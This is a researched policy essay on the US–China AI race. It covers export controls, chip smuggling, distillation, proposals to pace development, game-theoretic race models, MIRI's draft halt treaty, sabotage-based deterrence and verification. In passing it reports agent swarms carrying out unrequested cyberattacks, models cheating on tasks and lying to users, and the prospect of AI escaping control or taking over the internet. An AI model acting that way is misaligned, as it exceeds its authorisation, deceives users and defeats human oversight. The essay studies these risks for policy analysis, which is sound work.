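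Far fewer than that arrived. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). The chips in Hong Kong together have roughly two thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

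Washington tightened its rules that same month to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they were not allowed to buy. The earlier controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, and Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on rented chips in South-East Asia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Linked data centres that pool their resources count as one. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days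 to obtain a licence.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to ship more. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Some lawmakers want to go further. The House has passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Senators have proposed to track chips and to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

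Smugglers send hardware to China without licences. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. American authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips. McGuire says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei's own chips in 2023 and 2024.

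China could avoid the cost of training a model by stealing its weights, but it would still need chips to run the model, so export controls limit what it would gain from the theft. That limit matters most in an intelligence explosion, where the advantage comes from running vast numbers of copies at once. The November rule also abolished a Biden-era export category for model weights, but the category's licensing requirement would not have stopped theft.

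Distillation is harder to prevent because it starts with ordinary use of a product. A laboratory opens thousands of accounts under false names, sends an American model large numbers of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic says this yields near-frontier ability at a fraction of the cost. It wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal and companies to share information about attackers. Anthropic sells the models being copied, so it would benefit commercially from these measures. A developer can block suspicious accounts, but the only sure protection is not to sell the model, which means giving up the revenue that pays for the next one. The follower still needs a minimum of compute, and will find it hard to get ahead by learning from another laboratory's answers.

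### Do the controls help China become self-reliant?

Critics say the controls push China to build an industry that no longer needs American chips. In April 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Chinese-made chips already dominated the Chinese market when the first H200s arrived in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

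Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and have not produced a serious rival to American compute. A chipmaker can hold a large share of a market that is short of chips while producing few of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It also expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

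China's conduct suggests that it wants self-reliance whatever the United States does. It kept blocking most H200s after the United States had approved them, which suggests it wasn't refusing weaker American chips just to be offered better ones, as McGuire thought. If China would build its own industry anyway, the controls do less to speed it up than critics fear. The critics' objection is stronger after 2030, when Huawei plans to start stacking circuits vertically to make up for its older manufacturing process. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 can reasonably ignore that date, but lost sales and a stronger Chinese industry are serious drawbacks for anyone who expects the contest to last decades.

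### Spending the lead on safety

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and companies and governments on both sides neglect safety for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China are more likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

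Four months later its chief executive proposed using the time to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he believed even "an extra year or two" of work could greatly reduce the risk.

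In the essay's passage on China, which Bauschard quotes, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. Suppose the lead is eight months and American laboratories drop to half speed while China continues at full speed. After 16 months, China draws level. The Americans have then reached the point they would otherwise have reached in eight months, so they have gained eight months. Stopping completely would also gain them eight months, but China would catch up sooner.

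The lead measured in 2026 is therefore too short for either plan. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would reduce an eight-month lead to two months, and he thought no country would dare to delay with a lead that short. Amodei's plan needs a year or two, which is longer than the whole lead. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be enough for his plan, but the United States might have to use all of that lead. Amodei wants export controls to widen the lead over three to five years, which is too late for a danger he expects within one year.

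The lead may buy somewhat more time than this arithmetic suggests. If Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models, they will also slow down when those models improve more slowly. A shortage of chips may also stop them from using the extra time well. But nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American models, so a government that planned a slowdown on this assumption would be taking a large risk.

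Some advocates of a decisive lead call pacing a gift to China. The present figures support that objection to a unilateral slowdown of a year or more. The objection is less persuasive against outside evaluators, who need not slow a laboratory much. Amodei says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, but this can be true only if the lead grows during the slowdown or China slows as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and again calls for "holding the line on export controls" while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

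Other critics do not trust companies to pace themselves. A national lead over China does not help a laboratory that fears losing customers to an American rival. Amodei acknowledges that agreements between competitors to slow down also raise legal difficulties. A company near the front has an interest in rules that hold back its challengers, and he notes that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. He also concedes in the second essay that being ahead speeds up the whole field, even if it gives a careful company more influence. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he now wants Congress to require them across the industry, along with audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Such a law would let Congress, rather than the companies, decide how fast to go. But it would not bind Chinese laboratories, so the length of the lead would still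 limit how much Congress could slow American ones.

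## Whether seeking a lead fuels a race, and whether an agreement could replace it

A country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to make its AI safer, but how much it chooses to give up depends partly on how its rival will respond. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

### A model of two racing teams

Each team in the model has a capability and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e measures enmity, so a team does not mind who wins if e is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if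 e is 1.

Suppose both teams know each other's capability, and the leader has safety level s and is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

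A lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5. The follower could overtake by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because it can also expect 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 by standing aside. If the leader doubles its lead to 0.4 in a way that embitters the follower and raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.4. Doubling the lead makes the outcome safer only if enmity less than doubles.

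More teams make the race more dangerous. If teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, every team knows the others' capabilities, and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five. The lead over the nearest competitor is the one that matters, and the best American laboratory's nearest competitor is usually another American laboratory.

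Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. Two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 67 per cent when they know, because neither can see that the race is close. This is a problem for arms control, which relies on openness, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

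The model fixes enmity in advance, so the rise in enmity in the example above comes from outside the model. It also leaves out theft, sabotage, war and treaties. The leader puts all its spare time into safety because the model includes no other use for it, whereas a real government might prefer to work on weapons, or a company on products.

The evidence from 2026 on that last point is mixed. Some company leaders called for pacing in September, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to do it, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a critic of the race, resigned from Anthropic the same month. But Leicht says that Trump had shown no interest in pacing and that not all of the industry was on board. A lead gives these people room to slow down, but it doesn't settle which of them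 decides whether to use it.

### If nobody can control the winner's AI

In the model, any team can make its AI completely safe if it goes slowly enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that has long worked on controlling superintelligence, thinks no team in any country could do that with present methods. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

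The reasoning starts from the fact that developers do not write an AI's goals. Instead, an automated process adjusts billions of weights until the system behaves well in training, and nobody can read from the weights how it will behave elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in a MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that developers still cannot stop today's models from cheating on tasks or lying to users, which ought to be much easier.

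Advocates of a decisive lead can answer that AI will do the safety research itself, which is how Aschenbrenner expects to use the time a lead provides. Scher and colleagues doubt this will work, because early AGI may not be capable enough to solve the problem and a system that is capable enough may be too dangerous to trust.

MIRI is more pessimistic than most of the field. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. But Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent risk would be enough to justify a halt.

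In his 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that superintelligence was probably not far off and that the laboratories' security was poor. But he objected that the plan needs a government wise enough to understand the danger yet reckless enough to gamble anyway, when it could work with its allies to block the technology.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce a halt that might last decades. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would have covered it.

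Under the proposed agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each can perform at most 10^15 operations a second and averages half that in practice, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the banned scale.

Limits on computing power alone would not be enough, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10^22 operations would achieve what takes 10^24 today. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering.

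They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that governments could abuse the powers they gained over researchers and data centres. They answer the last concern by arguing that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

Timing is a bigger problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before AI can automate AI research, because a dangerous model that already exists can do harm without further training. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is much more intrusive. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The draft may therefore now be too weak to achieve its purpose, even though it was already stricter than either government would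 accept.

### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that governments know this. They argue that China would then have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. The United States could also lose control of a system stronger than any army, and even if it kept control, a few Americans would hold that power over all the others.

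The risk of war is the hardest objection for advocates to answer. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and leave no spare months for safety. China would therefore be most tempted to attack if the United States had the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants.

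Advocates can reasonably reply to the first objection that a government can prepare before its rival starts racing, and that starting early may be the easiest way to win. This works only if the preparations don't prompt the rival to start racing too.

Katzke and Futerman also dispute that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs give each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table has the last two the wrong way round, but the text makes the intended order clear.)

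Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint then brings 10p on average, and racing brings 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth, so on these numbers even quite poor inspections would be enough to justify it.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a government would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would not race. If it were above 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Someone who expects the winner to keep control of its AI and avoid a war will choose a high number, while MIRI would choose one near zero. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

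Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, applied a similar argument to Amodei's coalition of democracies. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he called the contest a suicide race, because nobody yet knew how to control what the winner would build. He wanted each government to impose binding safety standards on its own AI companies, as it does on drug makers, while still allowing AI tools that people can control. Neither country would need to trust the other, since each would be protecting itself from its own laboratories. But both governments would have to share Tegmark's view of the danger, because one that thought the risk was small would see its rival's standards as a chance to get ahead.

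### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe responses escalating from spying and covert interference to cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, which wanted America to be two generations ahead in chips. The two positions are compatible because a country can have better chips without trying to be the only one with superintelligence. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy, adds that voluntary pauses by industry cannot stop the race.

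China would probably detect an American bid for superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises treating China as a competent actor with advanced espionage, and argues that American projects are unlikely to keep its spies out. It also observes that an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than one that obeyed Washington. China would therefore still have a motive to oppose the bid even if the United States promised to be careful.

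Whether China would act on the motive is less clear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons for doubt in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres over software that looks harmless. According to the paper, an attack would become more likely if the other side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so a government might also act on a false alarm.

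Aschenbrenner also takes the danger of sabotage seriously. He would offer China a deal once an American victory was certain, partly to avoid a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But that offer would come late, because China's incentive to strike would have been growing until then. The threat of sabotage seems real enough to make a dash for monopoly dangerous, but too uncertain to prevent one.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

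In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with something to gain. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first.

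China's reluctance to import the H200 chips that Washington had approved supports the same conclusion. It would make sense if Beijing expected a contest lasting decades and put its own chip industry first, but Aschenbrenner describes a race decided within a few years.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence. American laboratories set the same goal years before the US government took an interest, so the Chinese government's indifference may not last. A secret Chinese programme is also possible, though it would need data centres large enough to be visible to satellites.

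In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the CCP woke up to AGI, without claiming that China was already racing. He expected soaring revenues and the automation of software engineering to wake it. His critics think American talk of racing is more likely to do so. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his essay helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. Both could be right, since a government can respond to both the technology and its rival's speeches, but Washington can control only the speeches.

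In an essay of September 2026, Amodei called for pacing AI development and for tighter export controls. China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and the foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei admits pacing would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

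The race model would predict this reaction if the means of widening a lead also raise enmity. But it is weak evidence, because governments often reject in public what they will discuss in private, and the ministry was answering a company executive's personal essay. Singer thinks China's position may change once its own companies see dangerous behaviour in their models. Anthropic believes talks will go better when the American lead is larger, and a week of angry reactions when the lead is about eight months cannot refute that, though it suggests that Beijing reacts first to the part of the argument about chips.

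### Breakout and verification

Aschenbrenner argues that a country could gain a dangerous advantage by breaking a treaty to halt AI, so his case does not depend on China being unusually dishonest. In a note to Situational Awareness, he compares a halt to total nuclear disarmament, after which the first country to build a few weapons could threaten everyone. The nuclear cuts of the 1980s, by contrast, left too many warheads for cheating to bring much advantage. He also cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War, which he says reduced stability because the technology was changing fast.

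In the trust dilemma, this raises the payoff for racing alone. It also makes timing critical. Suppose inspectors would need three months to notice a secret project, and the other side would need three more to stop it or catch up. The project would succeed only if it finished within those six months.

An agreement can lengthen the time a government would need to race ahead after breaking it. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, and they accept that this shortens the warning. Their inspections are meant to catch secret violations. If a government expelled the inspectors and started training, the others would have to rely on sanctions and, as a last resort, on disrupting the project. Disrupting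 a nuclear power's project would be the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, except that a treaty would define when it is justified.

Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because it is hard to verify. Inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to endanger the country inspected. This trade-off is easiest to manage when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that a government could keep separate from its military computers.

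That was more convincing in 2024. The largest data centres now both train new models and serve paying customers, so inspectors would have to tell one use from the other inside the building. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to do this, but until those exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". In the longer run, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to put superintelligence within reach of ordinary hardware, which inspectors could not detect by checking data centres.

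Aschenbrenner is right that an agreement would be fragile if one side could break it and pull ahead within months. But the lead he favors is itself only months long, and China might try to destroy it. The case for arms control is strongest for an agreement made early, while dangerous training still needs thousands of chips in places that inspectors can find.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

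Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign their draft all at once. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, as earlier arms control did. One modest precedent came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, much as the NSCAI had recommended, though the agreement did not include inspections.

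A limit on training would require far more of both countries. In mid-September 2026 Trump did not want pacing, and Beijing had just rejected it. This was the background to Trump's meetings with Xi that month and in November. Joint research on safety is an easier subject for such meetings, and Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if other efforts fail. It would not require either country to open its data centres or slow down, so it could make superintelligence safer to build without making anyone less eager to build it first.
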